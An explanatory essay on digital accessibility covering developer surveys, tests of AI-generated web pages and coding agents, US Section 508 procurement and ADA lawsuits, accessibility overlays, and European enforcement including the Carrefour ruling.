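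Much of this happens because Android's ready-made image button draws its picture and responds to taps even if the developer leaves its label empty. Early toolkits likewise left the wording of buttons to each developer. If a toolkit refused to build an app with an unlabelled button, developers in a hurry might type "button", as some web authors write "image" as the text alternative for a picture. In 2025 WebAIM found that 13.4% of the text alternatives on home pages were questionable or repetitive.

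### Why developers leave the rules out

Researchers have asked developers about accessibility since at least the 1990s, and the answers have changed little. *Accessibility people, you go work on that thing of yours over there* (2025) summarises early studies in which web professionals, product designers and usability experts seldom followed accessibility standards. They blamed confusing guidelines and a lack of time, training and support from managers.

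Later surveys add detail, though each reached a different group:

| Study | Who answered | Main findings |
|---|---|---|
| Bi, Xia and colleagues (2021), in *Accessibility in Software Practice* | 15 interviewees and 365 survey respondents in 26 countries | Projects often handle accessibility in a simple way with short-term goals, and organisational factors strongly affect the outcome |
| *Exploring the Need of Accessibility Education in the Software Industry* (2024) | 269 software professionals in India | Awareness is low and skilled engineers are scarce; 69.9% want training; junior staff engage less than senior staff |
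| *Practitioner Views on Mobile App Accessibility* (2026) | Ten mobile developers who had left accessibility out | Four had no requirement to include it, and three lacked experience |

Training would help some of these people. Mobile developers who ask about accessibility on Stack Overflow see its value but find it hard to implement, according to *Exploring Accessibility Trends and Challenges in Mobile App Development* (2024). But people who post such questions have already decided to try. Bi and colleagues also discarded responses from anyone with no direct or indirect experience of accessibility work, and the projects of the remaining 365 respondents still tended to do the minimum.

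The ten mobile developers are too few to generalise from, but they matter most here because they knew they had left accessibility out. The most common reason they gave was that nobody had asked for it. One respondent would add the features only if the app's audience explicitly needed them or the app earned a stable income. Cabana and colleagues would have classed this lack of demand as an outside obstacle, which a training course does not remove.

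A related problem is that a company can appoint accessibility specialists and then treat the whole subject as their responsibility. The designer who picks the grey and the developer who builds the form then both assume that someone else will deal with it. The remark in the title of the 2025 study describes this arrangement rather well. The specialists do exist, as more than 8,500 certifications from the International Association of Accessibility Professionals show, but if they are brought in after the design is finished, they can only list its faults.

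WebAIM's *Tolerating Inaccessibility* (2026) goes further and argues that barriers persist because organisations find it easy to overlook what they do to disabled people. On this view, the lack of time and training that developers complain of results from organisations' priorities. The Android figures give this some support, because buttons lacked labels even in popular apps, which presumably have more money and staff behind them than obscure ones. Government home pages, whose owners have had legal duties for longer, do have fewer errors.

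### Pages written by AI

AI models now write a large share of new interface code, which offers an unusual test of the training explanation. Current models can generate an accurate explanation of the contrast rule on request, so if ignorance were the main obstacle, the pages they produce should meet the rule.

The GAAD Foundation, a charity that promotes digital accessibility, tests this with AIMAC, the AI Model Accessibility Checker. In the January 2026 round, 37 models each built 28 kinds of web page from prompts that did not mention accessibility. The foundation then ran each page through axe-core, a widely used checker, and scored the faults it found. A missing form label costs 5 points and low-contrast text costs 2, and repeats of the same fault add progressively less, by the formula

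score = weight × (1 + k × log₂ N)

where N is the number of instances and k is 0.33 for contrast. Thirty-two pieces of faint text therefore cost 2 × (1 + 0.33 × 5) = 5.3 points, about the same as one unlabelled field. A model's final score is the median over its 28 pages.

The best model, OpenAI's GPT 5.2 Pro, scored 2.77, and the worst, Google's Gemini 3 Pro Preview, scored 10.65. Both have since been replaced, but Gemini 3 Pro Preview had itself done worse than its predecessor, so newer models are not always better at this. Low contrast made up 82.8% of faults. Missing text alternatives, which affect more than half of human-built home pages, were not among the six most common faults.

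The models seem to have learned to add text alternatives but not to provide enough contrast. A text alternative sits beside its image in the code, so a model that has seen many good examples can supply one. To judge contrast, the model has to work out which text colour will appear on which background, and the two may be set in different parts of the code. The foundation warns that tools have to examine the finished page in a real browser to check contrast.

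*Can Vibe Coding Produce Accessible Websites* (Huq, Haider and colleagues, 2026) tested coding agents, which are models that can also run tools, test their work and revise it, on a more realistic job. Three agents, running four models including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5, built 90 websites in total, each one a course catalogue, a meal planner or a travel journal. A script then clicked through each site as a visitor would, and three checkers examined what appeared along the way, which catches faults that a scan of the home page alone would miss.

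None of the 90 sites passed, although 80 of them did everything the brief had asked. All 90 had low-contrast text, on about 63 elements per site. The agents often defined a faint grey once and reused it in tables, buttons and secondary text.

The records of the agents' work show that nearly half of the actions in an average run went on checking the result, but none of the 90 runs included an accessibility check. In 39 of the 81 runs whose reasoning the researchers could read, the agent mentioned accessibility, but the sites from those runs did not score significantly better. More reasoning effort did not help significantly either. The agents seem a lot like the paediatricians who knew the vaccine recommendation and did not follow it.

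Huq and colleagues then rebuilt 24 of the sites using "Skills", files of instructions that an agent reads when they seem to fit its task. They took two popular accessibility Skills from GitHub and adjusted them so that agents would use them without a prompt from the user. One covered accessibility in general, and the other included scripts that calculate contrast. The accessibility score below is 100 minus the average of the percentage of elements with a fault and the percentage of testable criteria that the site broke.

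| | No Skill | General Skill | Contrast Skill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elements with low contrast | 12.5% | 4.6% | 4.0% |
| Accessibility score | 88.1 | 92.1 | 92.6 |
| Functions that worked | 97.4% | 78.4% | 94.3% |
| Runs that included an accessibility check | 0 of 24 | 11 of 24 | 19 of 24 |

Both Skills removed most of the contrast faults, but neither produced a fully accessible site. Some repairs created new barriers. For example, an agent might give a button that reads "Search" a more descriptive hidden name, such as "Find a recipe". When a person who controls the computer by voice says "click Search", the computer finds no button with that name.

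Three blind testers also tried six of the better-scoring sites. On the three built without a Skill, the testers reported between two and ten problems each. The automated check counted 25 faulty elements on the travel site, where the testers reported two or three problems, and only 15 on the meal planner, where they reported between five and ten. Faint text doesn't affect people who cannot see the screen, so a count made up mostly of contrast faults is a poor guide to the problems blind users will meet. With the general Skill, the testers found fewer problems in five of nine comparisons and more in one.

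Other attempts have fed the checker's results back into the work. *Large Language Models for Web Accessibility* (2026), a review of this research, includes a study in which two models brought the measured severity of accessibility issues to zero after reflecting on their own output. *CodeA11y* (2025) describes an assistant that builds accessibility into ordinary coding, after a user study found shortcomings in how people working with AI assistants handle it. A tool that automatically checks every page before anyone sees it removes the need to ask for a check, the step at which most human developers and all 90 of the agents' runs failed.

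It is less certain that companies will switch such checks on by default. The general Skill used about 53% more tokens, the units of text by which AI companies charge, and in the meal planner the share of functions that worked fell from 93% to 62.5%. Huq and colleagues recommend that agents retest a site's functions after every accessibility repair. Until agents do so reliably, a team that judges a site by whether its functions work has a good reason to turn the Skill off.

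## Accessibility law for governments and their suppliers

The most common reason mobile developers gave for leaving out accessibility was that nobody had asked for it. US federal agencies have a legal duty to ask, because Section 508 of the Rehabilitation Act, as amended in 1998, requires them to give disabled employees and members of the public access to information comparable to everyone else's. The standards under the act adopt the level A and AA criteria of WCAG 2.0 and apply to software and documents as well as websites.

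Agencies buy much of their technology, so the law works largely through purchasing. It places no duty on software companies, which may keep selling forms with pale grey hints. But a company that wants federal contracts has a reason to make the hints darker, and it will probably sell the improved product to its other customers too.

### One purchase, step by step

Suppose an agency needs software for booking appointments. The rules are in *FAR Overhaul*, a rewrite of the federal purchasing regulations, and the General Services Administration (GSA), which helps other agencies buy things, publishes guidance on following them. Together they describe a purchase like this:

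1. The office that needs the software checks whether an exception applies, for example because the software is part of a national security system. Booking software has no such exception, so the office lists the standards that it must meet.
2. The office looks at what is on the market and collects vendors' accessibility reports.
3. The agency invites bids, states the accessibility requirements and asks each bidder for a report on its product.
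4. Each vendor writes its own report, usually on the Voluntary Product Accessibility Template (VPAT), a form from a trade association, the Information Technology Industry Council. For every criterion the vendor enters "supports", "partially supports", "does not support", "not applicable" or "not evaluated".
5. The agency compares the bids and tests the vendors' claims.
6. If no product fully conforms, the agency buys the one that best meets the standards. It has to record its market research, the requirements that the product fails and the reasons for its choice. It must also give disabled people another way to get the same service.
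7. After signing the contract, the agency checks what the vendor delivers, reports any faults and tests each new version.

The wording of accessibility conformance reports can mislead buyers. A vendor whose booking form has one pale grey hint could enter "partially supports" for contrast, which sounds like a qualified pass. GSA's guide *Understanding Vendor Claims in Accessibility Conformance Reports for Section 508 Conformance* explains that the term means the product does not conform.

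Agencies usually use Step 6 to buy a product that doesn't conform. They less often claim that a conforming product would impose an undue burden or fundamentally alter the technology. In GSA's *FY 2025 Section 508 Assessment Report*, eight agencies listed 979 "best meets" exemptions in force, while eight listed 45 for undue burden and eight listed 34 for fundamental alteration. The exemption is sensible, because agencies can't suspend services until conforming software exists. But if every vendor's product has the same fault, agencies will buy one of them anyway, and the vendors have little reason to fix it. About two thirds of agencies don't write plans for the alternative access that the exemption requires.

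GSA asked 60 agencies, four of which buy no technology, how often they carry out each part of the process. "Almost always" means at least 90% of the time.

| Part of the purchase | Agencies that almost always do it |
|---|---|
| Consider accessibility in market research | 38% |
| Include all the applicable requirements when inviting bids | 48% |
| Consider accessibility when evaluating bids | 42% |
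| Put clauses in the contract that hold the vendor to account | 38% |
| Report faults to the vendor when they find them | 45% |
| Verify that the delivered product conforms | 30% |

Agencies are better at writing requirements than at checking whether vendors have met them, and about a quarter rarely or never check. Agencies that did more testing and repair tended to have more conforming technology, but those with better purchasing procedures did not have noticeably more. An agency that copies the standard accessibility clause into its contracts and never tests the product has adopted the visible part of the law, much as the firms Edelman studied adopted grievance procedures.

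### Vendors' reports on their own products

Agencies told GSA that vendors' reports are inconsistent or unreliable. The best evidence on this comes from university libraries, which ask for the same form when they buy databases and electronic journals. *Assessing the Accuracy of Vendor-Supplied Accessibility Documentation* (DeLancey, 2015) compared 17 vendors' reports with automated scans of their products. The scans could test 189 of the entries and contradicted 37 of them, or about one in five. Sixteen of the 17 reports had at least one such error. Nine vendors claimed full marks for text alternatives, but the scans found faulty images in 14 of the 17 products, so at least six of the nine were wrong.

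The true error rate was probably higher, because the scans covered three pages per product and could not test entries that need human judgement. Some vendors seem to have been confused rather than dishonest. One was supposed to explain how users could skip repeated navigation links, but wrote that its "pages can be bookmarked".

Vendors now supply these reports much more readily. Only one of DeLancey's 17 vendors had published its report, and another still hadn't sent one ten months after the library asked. In *Voluntary Product Accessibility Templates*, Tucker, Rall and Ireton (2026) looked for reports from 15 academic publishers and database companies. All 15 had one, and 13 had put it on their websites. Of the nine vendors that said who had done the testing, seven had done it themselves.

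It is less clear that the reports have become more accurate. Tucker and colleagues cite a 2020 study in which Willis and O'Reilly tested products by hand and found that only 10% of the reports fully matched their results. They also interviewed four librarians, who found the reports useful but did not trust them without testing. One, with more than ten years' experience, had seen the reports become more accurate.

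Testing takes time that most buyers don't have. One librarian said that setting up the process took nearly 80% of their working time for several months, and another said accessibility "has kind of eaten my job". Libraries across the country are testing the same products separately. The librarians wanted to share the work, and GSA is building a central repository of vendors' reports to reduce duplicate testing in the federal government. A shared test is also harder for a vendor to ignore, since many customers will see the result.

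### How far federal agencies conform

Congress requires GSA to assess every year how well agencies follow Section 508. For the 2025 fiscal year, GSA gave agencies' technology an average conformance score of 1.96 out of 5. The U.S. Access Board's *General Services Administration Publishes Annual Governmentwide Section 508 Assessment* (2026) acknowledges that the government "continues to fall short" of its legal obligations.

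Agencies reported how much of their technology they had tested in the past year and how much of that fully conformed. The last column is the product of the two shares.

| Technology | Tested | Fully conformed, of those tested | Shown to conform, of all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public web pages | 37% | 72% | 27% |
| Electronic documents | 25% | 38% | 10% |
| Software | 5% | 47% | 2% |
| Hardware | 4% | 83% | 3% |

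The 72% for web pages comes from pages that agencies chose to test, and GSA notes that agencies testing a narrow selection tend to report better results. On each agency's ten most visited public pages, the figure was 37%, and 12 of the 60 agencies had not tested theirs. Even 37% may be too high, since WebAIM estimated in 2019 that perhaps fewer than 1% of popular home pages fully met level AA. Federal pages could be far better than that, but light testing would also produce high rates.

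The year before, 23% of the most visited public websites fully conformed, according to Federal News Network's *Five takeaways from GSA’s latest Section 508 assessment*. GSA warns against reading the rise to 37% as progress, because fewer agencies took part and fewer of them reported lacking the resources to test, an answer that had counted as zero.

The most common faults on agencies' top web pages include missing text alternatives and low contrast, as on commercial sites. Only 27% of agencies require accessibility training, and 12% to 17%, depending on the type of technology, test with disabled users before release. About 70% have no deadline for fixing faults, but 80% to 90% of those with one usually meet it. Agencies that set deadlines are probably better organised, but their record suggests that many of the faults are fixable. GSA cannot force anyone to fix them, and it has asked Congress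 to strengthen enforcement and to have agencies independently validate their most used public services.

### Government and commercial home pages

In WebAIM's 2025 scan, US government (.gov) home pages averaged 19.6 detected errors, compared with 49.8 for .com home pages. This 60% gap is much larger than any year-to-year change WebAIM has measured, and it is what we would expect if the law worked.

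But government pages differ from commercial ones in other ways. They seldom carry advertising, which often introduces faults. They may also have fewer elements, and so fewer places for a fault to occur. Marketing departments probably have less say over how they look.

States, counties and cities also use .gov addresses, and Section 508 doesn't bind them in the same way as federal agencies. If their home pages are as good as the federal ones, something other than Section 508 must explain much of the gap. One possible explanation is the U.S. Web Design System, a federal toolkit of accessible web components. The government has an obvious legal reason to maintain it, so its effect may be partly due to the law.

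A fairer test would compare federal pages with state pages, or with ad-free commercial pages of the same size. Until someone does this, the gap is reasonable evidence that government pages have fewer detectable faults, but much weaker evidence that Section 508 is the cause.

### Monitoring public websites in Europe

Under Section 508, the agency that owns a website also reports how accessible it is. The European Union's Web Accessibility Directive of 2016 adds an outside check by requiring each member state to monitor a sample of public bodies' websites and mobile apps and report the results to the European Commission. Public bodies must also publish an accessibility statement that tells users which parts of the site don't conform and how to complain. The UK kept this system after it left the EU. Its monitors send a site's owner a report of the faults they find, and the owner knows they will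 check the site again later.

In France, the state's digital directorate and Arcom, the regulator for broadcasting and online media, carry out the checks, according to the country's report to the Commission on the government's disability website, handicap.gouv.fr (2025). An easy-to-read summary on handicap.gouv.fr (2025) reports that the average site met 40% of the applicable French criteria in 2022 and 59% in 2024. Most of the improvement came from sites for essential administrative procedures, while local authorities' sites remained poor. Some of the rise could be due to differences in which sites the monitors chose. Fewer than half of public services published the required statement, though writing one is far easier than repairing a website.

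In June 2026, France's Court of Auditors found that only about 7% of the main public online procedures fully conformed, although a 2005 law had required public websites to be accessible.

The two French results are compatible because they measure different things. A site that meets 59 of 100 criteria counts as 59% in the average but as a failure in the auditors' figure. Full conformance is also very hard to reach. If 50 criteria apply to a site and it has a 95% chance of meeting each one independently, its chance of meeting all of them is 0.95⁵⁰, or about 8%. The share of sites that fully conform can therefore stay very low for years while the sites improve considerably. But a disabled person who cannot get past one step of a procedure cannot complete it, however many criteria the other steps meet.

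French law also lets Arcom give a public body formal notice to repair a site and then fine it up to €50,000 per service. On 6 July 2026 Arcom gave the ministry responsible for the tax website nine months to fix it (RTL, *Déclaration de revenus, consultation de l’avis d’imposition, messagerie… Le site des impôts*, 2026). The faults affected basic tasks such as filing a tax return.

A €50,000 fine is tiny for a tax ministry, and repairing the site may well cost more. The publicity could matter more than the fine, since the notice made the national news. The case is also a fair test of outside monitoring because the ministry, unlike perhaps many town halls, has the staff and budget to fix its site by the April 2027 deadline.

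### The US rule for states and cities

Title II of the Americans with Disabilities Act (ADA) of 1990 gives American states, counties and cities a general duty not to discriminate against disabled people in their services. For decades, though, no regulation defined an accessible website. The Department of Justice's *Extension of Compliance Dates for Nondiscrimination on the Basis of Disability* (2026) describes how the department spent 14 years writing such a regulation and then postponed its compliance dates.

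| Date | What the department did |
|---|---|
| July 2010 | Announced plans for a web rule and asked for comments |
| May 2016 | Asked for comments again, this time on state and local governments only |
| December 2017 | Withdrew both notices and said it was considering whether a rule was necessary |
| August 2023 | Proposed a rule, with two or three years to comply |
| April 2024 | Adopted WCAG 2.1 at level AA, with a deadline of 24 April 2026 for governments serving 50,000 people or more and 26 April 2027 for smaller ones |
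| 20 April 2026 | Moved both deadlines back by a year, four days before the first |

The postponement took effect immediately, and the department invited comments afterwards. It cited schools, universities and small governments that had written to say they lacked the money and staff. It also said that technology had not advanced as fast as it expected in 2024, and that generative AI could not yet reliably repair inaccessible content at scale. The department also feared lawsuits, because anyone excluded by a government's website can sue under Title II for a court order and legal fees. It said foreign actors might fund such suits to disrupt American government.

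The AI argument has some support, since the coding agents that Huq and colleagues tested never built a fully accessible site. But suitable instructions helped the agents considerably with contrast, and staff can use agents for the easier repairs.

The department also argued that governments lacked fair notice of what the law required, because the rule adopts the 2018 text of WCAG, which links to explanatory pages that W3C can edit at any time. This overstates the problem, since the 2018 text is fixed and only the success criteria count towards conformance. But the explanations do matter in borderline cases, such as W3C's late ruling against rounding contrast ratios up.

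The department estimated that the delay would save $2.8 billion over ten years. By its figures, about $1 billion of this comes from paying the set-up costs a year later, and $1.7 billion comes from skipping a year of upkeep while governments don't have to meet the standard. The department could not estimate the benefits that disabled people would lose. Its 2024 analysis had put the rule's average benefits, even with the later deadlines, at $4.5 billion a year and its costs at $3.2 billion. If that was about right, the delay probably loses more than it saves. The department replied that many governments would have missed the original deadline anyway, so the benefits would have come later. But then much of the cost would have come later too.

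In 2025, when the government asked the public to suggest regulations to cut, disability advocates had argued against a delay. The National Federation of the Blind wrote that the rule was already a compromise, after 14 years of consultation, and that a delay would severely harm disabled people. It added that no government has to make changes that would impose an undue burden. The department answered that governments would still have to spend time and money proving the burden in court. The Association on Higher Education and Disability and other groups argued that a delay would penalise colleges that had prepared, and that even complex learning technology can be accessible if its makers plan for it from the start.

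An association of schools argued the opposite, that a rushed deadline would push schools into ticking boxes. That is a real danger, but interviews by Tucker and colleagues, conducted before the postponement, suggest that the approaching deadline also led to useful work. Librarians who had collected vendors' reports for years began testing whether they were true. They also expected to stop waiting for complaints, because the rule requires a document to be accessible when a student first opens it. Previously, a student who could not read a document had to ask the library for an accessible copy. The department accepts that for another year some people will still have to ask and wait.

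Public bodies still have their general duty under the ADA, and people can still sue over it. The rule's new deadline for larger public bodies is 26 April 2027, but the department is considering changing the requirements too and has not ruled out another postponement. A city that starts work now can't be sure which standard it will have to meet, so waiting may save it money.

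## Accessibility law for private companies

American cities have a rule that names WCAG, although the Department of Justice keeps moving the deadline. No such rule covers private companies. Title III of the ADA, which does cover them, forbids discrimination in places open to the public, such as shops, hotels and restaurants. Congress passed it in 1990, before the public had access to the web, and it does not mention websites. Judges have had to decide whether it covers websites and, if so, what a company must do.

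### How the law reached websites

In an early case, the National Federation of the Blind sued the retailer Target over its website. In 2006 a federal court in California read the ADA as covering the services *of* a public place wherever the customer is, not only what happens inside a shop. Target settled in 2008.

Guillermo Robles, who is blind, tried at least twice to order a customised pizza online from Domino's, but said his screen reader could not read the site or the app. He sued in September 2016. The trial court agreed that the ADA covered both, but dismissed the case in 2017 because the Department of Justice had announced plans for web rules in 2010 and never issued any. Without such rules, the court thought it unfair to hold a company to WCAG.

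In *Robles v. Domino's Pizza* (2019), the Ninth Circuit reversed the dismissal. It held that the ADA applied to the site and the app because customers use them to buy from Domino's restaurants, which the law plainly covers. It also held that Domino's had fair notice that it must serve blind customers, because a law can impose a general duty without spelling out every detail. The department had by then withdrawn its plans for rules, so waiting for them would only have delayed the case. Robles was not asking the court to hold Domino's liable for failing to meet WCAG, which remained a private industry standard. But if the site violated the ADA, a court could order Domino's to meet WCAG as the remedy.

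In *Guillermo Robles v. Domino's Pizza LLC* (2021), the trial court in the Central District of California excluded expert testimony on how well Domino's website matched WCAG and asked whether a blind person could use it. Domino's own expert, who is blind, had managed to order a pizza but could not place an order for a later time, so even the defence's evidence showed that the site was not fully accessible. Domino's also pointed to a telephone line for blind customers, but Robles had twice waited more than 45 minutes before hanging up. The court awarded him $4,000 under a California law and ordered Domino's to make its website comply with WCAG 2.0. It did not specify a conformance level, although level A requires much less than level AAA. The parties settled almost six years after the suit began, as Law360 reported in *Domino's, Blind Patron Settle ADA Inaccessibility Suit Over Website, App*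 (2022).

Most lawsuits over inaccessible websites settle because the business has few defences, according to Business Law Today's *Digital Accessibility Under Title III of the ADA*. Settlements often name WCAG, and the Department of Justice has required level AA in many of its own. Many companies therefore first have to meet WCAG under a settlement with someone who sued them. Lawyers at Seyfarth Shaw, writing on Mondaq (2026), expect no federal rule for businesses soon because a 2025 executive order tells agencies to repeal ten regulations for each new one.

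### Who sues

Launey and Vu (2026), also of Seyfarth Shaw, which defends companies in these cases, counted the website accessibility suits filed in federal courts under Title III:

| 2017 | 2018 | 2019 | 2020 | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 814 | 2,258 | 2,256 | 2,523 | 2,895 | 3,255 | 2,794 | 2,452 | 3,117 |

Plaintiffs also sue in state courts. UsableNet's *2025 Year-End Digital Accessibility Lawsuit Report*, from a company that sells accessibility services, counts 3,195 federal suits in 2025 and 1,919 in New York and California state courts, a total of 5,114. UsableNet's federal count is close to Launey and Vu's, but UsableNet reports a slight fall from 2024 and Launey and Vu a 27% rise, so they must have counted 2024 differently. The 2026 total will probably be higher, since UsableNet's count to mid-June put the year on course for more than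 6,000 suits, according to Equidox's *2026 Midyear Accessibility Lawsuits* (2026).

A small number of law firms file a large share of the suits. Barclay Damon (2026) names three that have each filed more than 2,600 in federal court. One of their clients filed eight on a single day in January 2026. The ADA entitles a private plaintiff only to a court order and legal fees, so a lawyer's income depends on fees and settlements. According to a UsableNet post based on an interview with the defence lawyer John Magliery, plaintiffs' firms know roughly what a defence would cost a company, and they look for faults that free scanners such as WebAIM's WAVE can find within seconds. UsableNet adds that not every firm works this way and that many care about access.

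Courts also disagree about whether the ADA covers businesses without physical premises. Courts in California have held that it does not, while most federal trial judges in New York who have considered the question have held that it does. In 2025 plaintiffs filed 1,021 federal website suits in New York and four in California. New York's federal judges have since asked for more proof that a plaintiff meant to use the site, and many lawyers have moved to the state courts. In Illinois one firm filed 336 of the 505 federal Title III suits of all kinds in the first half of 2026, according to Vu, Launey and Ryan (2026). The yearly totals therefore depend heavily on where lawyers see an opportunity, so a rise in suits is poor evidence that websites have become less accessible.

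### Whether suits improve websites

Researchers compared archived web pages from five organisations that had been sued with pages from similar organisations that had not. They found evidence of improvement at Southwest Airlines, Priceline and Atlanta's public transport authority, but weaker evidence at AOL and the jewellery chain Claire's. A convenience sample of five organisations cannot settle whether lawsuits improve accessibility, but the comparison with unsued organisations makes the study a better test than most.

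Domino's also changed after Robles sued, but slowly. It added the helpline only after the suit began. By 2020 the company's expert could order through the app, which Robles could not do four years earlier. In the meantime Domino's had made about 7,600 changes to the website and 5,200 to the app, roughly seven a day in total. It clearly had the staff to repair the site, but each change could also introduce a new fault.

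Accessibility lawsuits have had no visible effect on the web as a whole. Plaintiffs filed more than 19,000 in US federal courts from 2019 to 2025, while the share of home pages with detected failures fell by three percentage points. But WebAIM's sample of a million home pages is worldwide, and the owner of an ordinary site runs little risk of a suit. Large American retailers run a far higher risk. UsableNet reports that 36% of the 500 largest online retailers faced at least one suit in 2025. Scans of those retailers' sites before and after a suit would be much better evidence of the suits' effect than the worldwide average.

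Companies that settle a case are often sued again. UsableNet counted 1,427 suits in 2025 against companies that had already been sued, equal to 45% of federal filings. According to the law firm Hunton, the restaurant chain Hooters had settled with one plaintiff by agreeing to a repair plan when another brought a nearly identical suit, and a federal appeals court ruled that the settlement did not block the second suit.

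UsableNet takes repeat suits as a sign of superficial repairs, a problem it sells a remedy for. In a post on the company's blog, *Why Settling One ADA Claim Doesn't Prevent the Next*, Rosenthal (2026) similarly concludes from conversations with defence lawyers that the conditions that drew the first claim often remain after the case closes. But plaintiffs' firms may also prefer companies known to settle, and they can find some fault on almost any site, so a company that fixed most of its faults after the first suit could still face a second. The figure shows that a suit rarely produces a site without faults, but not how many faults it removes.

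### Overlays

A company that fears a lawsuit can pay developers to repair its website or buy an overlay, a script sold as a way to make the site accessible. The owner pastes one line of code into the site, and whenever someone opens a page, the script loads and changes what their browser displays. It typically adds an icon that opens a panel for enlarging text, strengthening contrast or stopping animations. It may also try to add missing labels and text alternatives by guessing what each element is for. The American Foundation for the Blind (AFB) points out that the overlay does not change the site's own code.

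The panel could darken the pale grey hint on the sign-up form for anyone who opened the panel. W3C accepts a clearly visible control that switches to stronger contrast, so this is the task overlays suit best. A missing label is harder to fix because the script has to work out from the surrounding code whether an empty box is for an email address or a surname, and a wrong guess gives a blind visitor false information.

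The best-documented overlay is accessiBe's accessWidget. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which acts against deceptive advertising, described the company's promises in its complaint, *In the Matter of accessiBe Inc. and accessiBe Ltd*. The panel would cover about 30% of WCAG's requirements, artificial intelligence would handle the other 70% within 48 hours, and a new scan every 24 hours would keep the site compliant. The price was $490 a year for a site under 1,000 pages.

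The FTC's manual tests of sites with the overlay found faults such as these:

- A screen reader announced a picture of steak as "Brown bread on white ceramic plate".
- A mortgage calculator showed a down payment of 20%, but a blind user heard only the word "text".
- Someone using a keyboard could not move from one month to another in a booking form.
- A menu marked "desserts" as selected while the page listed appetizers.

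Today's AI models would probably recognise the steak. According to the complaint, accessiBe's own testers had found errors on nearly every site they checked. The complaint also alleged that the company paid for articles that looked like independent reviews, including $1,900 for one on a web design blog, which disclosed the connection only after readers objected.

In January 2025 the FTC announced that accessiBe would pay $1 million to settle these allegations, and it later made the settlement final. The order bars the company from claiming without evidence that its automated products can make any website conform to WCAG, and each violation can cost it up to $51,744. The company may still sell the overlay. The FTC applied advertising law, which protects the businesses that bought the overlay, and the order does not directly help blind customers who use their sites.

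Blind and low-vision people rated overlays poorly in a survey and interviews by Makati, Tigwell and Shinohara, which the University of Washington's accessibility centre, CREATE, summarises in *Accessibility overlays can make websites less accessible* (2024). Of 34 people who rated an overlay, 16 called it not at all effective, eight not very effective, seven somewhat effective and three very effective. Of all respondents, 42% had stopped using sites with overlays, most often because the sites had become less accessible. Some overlays have a screen reader mode that clashed with the screen reader the person was already running. A few participants did benefit from changes to text size or contrast. The sample is small and people with bad experiences may have been more likely to respond, but these limits do not explain the clashes. *From Struggle to Success* (2026), a paper on helping screen reader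 users, cites other studies that report the same conflict.

Auditors have started to reject overlays too. The German accessibility organisation BIK disqualifies sites that use them from its certification, according to LFLegal, a disability lawyer's website. Overlays also offer little protection in court. UsableNet's monthly figures for 2025 add up to 1,416 suits against companies that used one, or 28% of all the suits it counted. UsableNet does not give the share of similar companies that use overlays, so these figures do not show whether an overlay raises or lowers the risk of being sued.

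Overlays are the clearest case of symbolic compliance in web accessibility. The icon in the corner suggests to visitors, managers and perhaps judges that the company has dealt with accessibility, but the underlying code is unchanged. Participants in the 2024 survey thought companies bought overlays to meet legal goals. But many buyers were probably sincere. A small shop owner who paid $490 after reading what looked like an independent review had reason to think the problem was solved, and in that case the seller was the deceptive party.

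Judges have not come to trust overlays the way they came to trust the grievance procedures that Edelman studied, probably because outsiders can easily check a website. Any blind customer can find out that the checkout doesn't work, whereas a rejected job applicant cannot inspect how a firm handled other applications.

### The European Accessibility Act

The European Union adopted the European Accessibility Act in 2019, and its requirements have applied since 28 June 2025. Unlike the ADA, the act names the products and services it covers. Bird & Bird's *Digital accessibility* lists computers, smartphones, cash machines and e-readers among the products, and online shops, consumer banking, e-books and parts of passenger transport among the services. Service providers with fewer than ten employees and at most €2 million in turnover are exempt. Companies are also exempt if they can show that compliance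 would impose a disproportionate burden or fundamentally alter the service.

The act requires services to be perceivable, operable, understandable and robust, which are WCAG's four principles. A European standard, EN 301 549, sets out the detailed requirements and builds on WCAG 2.1. A company that meets an officially recognised European standard is legally presumed to comply with the act. A company can comply in another way, but it must then show that it does. European standards bodies published a new version of EN 301 549, based on WCAG 2.2, in September 2026.

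Each country enforces the act itself. The table shows what authorities outside France had done as of the latest reports. Most of this information comes from Level Access, another seller of accessibility services, and the law firm Taylor Wessing (2026).

| Country | Action so far | Penalties |
|---|---|---|
| Czechia | Inspected 47 online shops and found violations at 10 | Four fines of €800 to €1,000, for missing accessibility statements |
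| Austria | Opened 84 proceedings by June 2026, of which 74 were still pending | None |
| Germany | Began work in September 2025 and is questioning companies that reported their own faults | None reported |
| Sweden | Examined the home page, a product page and the search function of large retailers; received 124 complaints | None reported |
| Italy | Since May 2026, sets a deadline for repairs before starting formal sanctions | None reported |

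Austria's enforcement is less lenient than its lack of penalties suggests. Only ten of its 84 proceedings had closed by June, and the authority advises companies before it punishes them. It had opened 36 of the pending cases on its own initiative, including 22 against banks. No American agency does this for websites, and most of the pressure on American companies comes from private lawsuits.

The Czech fines, the first that any country has publicly reported under the act, were for missing accessibility statements. An inspector can see within a minute whether a shop has a statement, but testing its checkout takes much longer. A company could avoid this kind of fine by writing the statement in an afternoon, without otherwise changing its website.

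### Carrefour and Auchan

The most demanding decision so far came from a private case in France. In July 2025 two associations of blind and visually impaired people, apiDV and Droit Pluriel, sent formal notices to the retailers Auchan, Carrefour, E. Leclerc and Picard. The associations were dissatisfied with the responses and went to court in November.

Carrefour did not deny that it had a duty. Its own audit found that its online shop met 71.21% of the French accessibility criteria, and it argued that the court should ask whether disabled people could use the service in practice. On 4 June 2026 the court in Caen rejected that argument. It held that a judge must examine each criterion, and that an online shop "must be fully accessible". The remaining faults included missing text alternatives, low contrast and poorly labelled links. The court gave Carrefour six months to fix them, until about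 4 December 2026, after which it owes €500 for each day of delay. The court refused to shut down the site and app in the meantime because that would have hurt every other customer too. It awarded the associations €10,000.

The Domino's court had used nearly the opposite test, ignoring WCAG in deciding whether the company had broken the law and looking instead at what a blind customer could do. Carrefour's argument has some merit, because Power and colleagues found that many of the problems blind users met fell outside WCAG, and a site can fail several criteria on pages that hardly anyone visits. But a test of practical use gives a company little idea of where it stands until someone sues. Carrefour was able to measure its own shortfall because it had a list of criteria.

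A 100% requirement is hard to verify and maintain. Brajnik and colleagues found that even experienced evaluators often disagree about a criterion, so two competent auditors could easily differ on whether Carrefour has reached 100%. A single new banner could also bring the site back below it. The penalty is modest too. A full year of delay would cost €182,500, which may be less than the repairs. Carrefour's stronger reasons to comply are probably the publicity and the risk of a higher penalty later.

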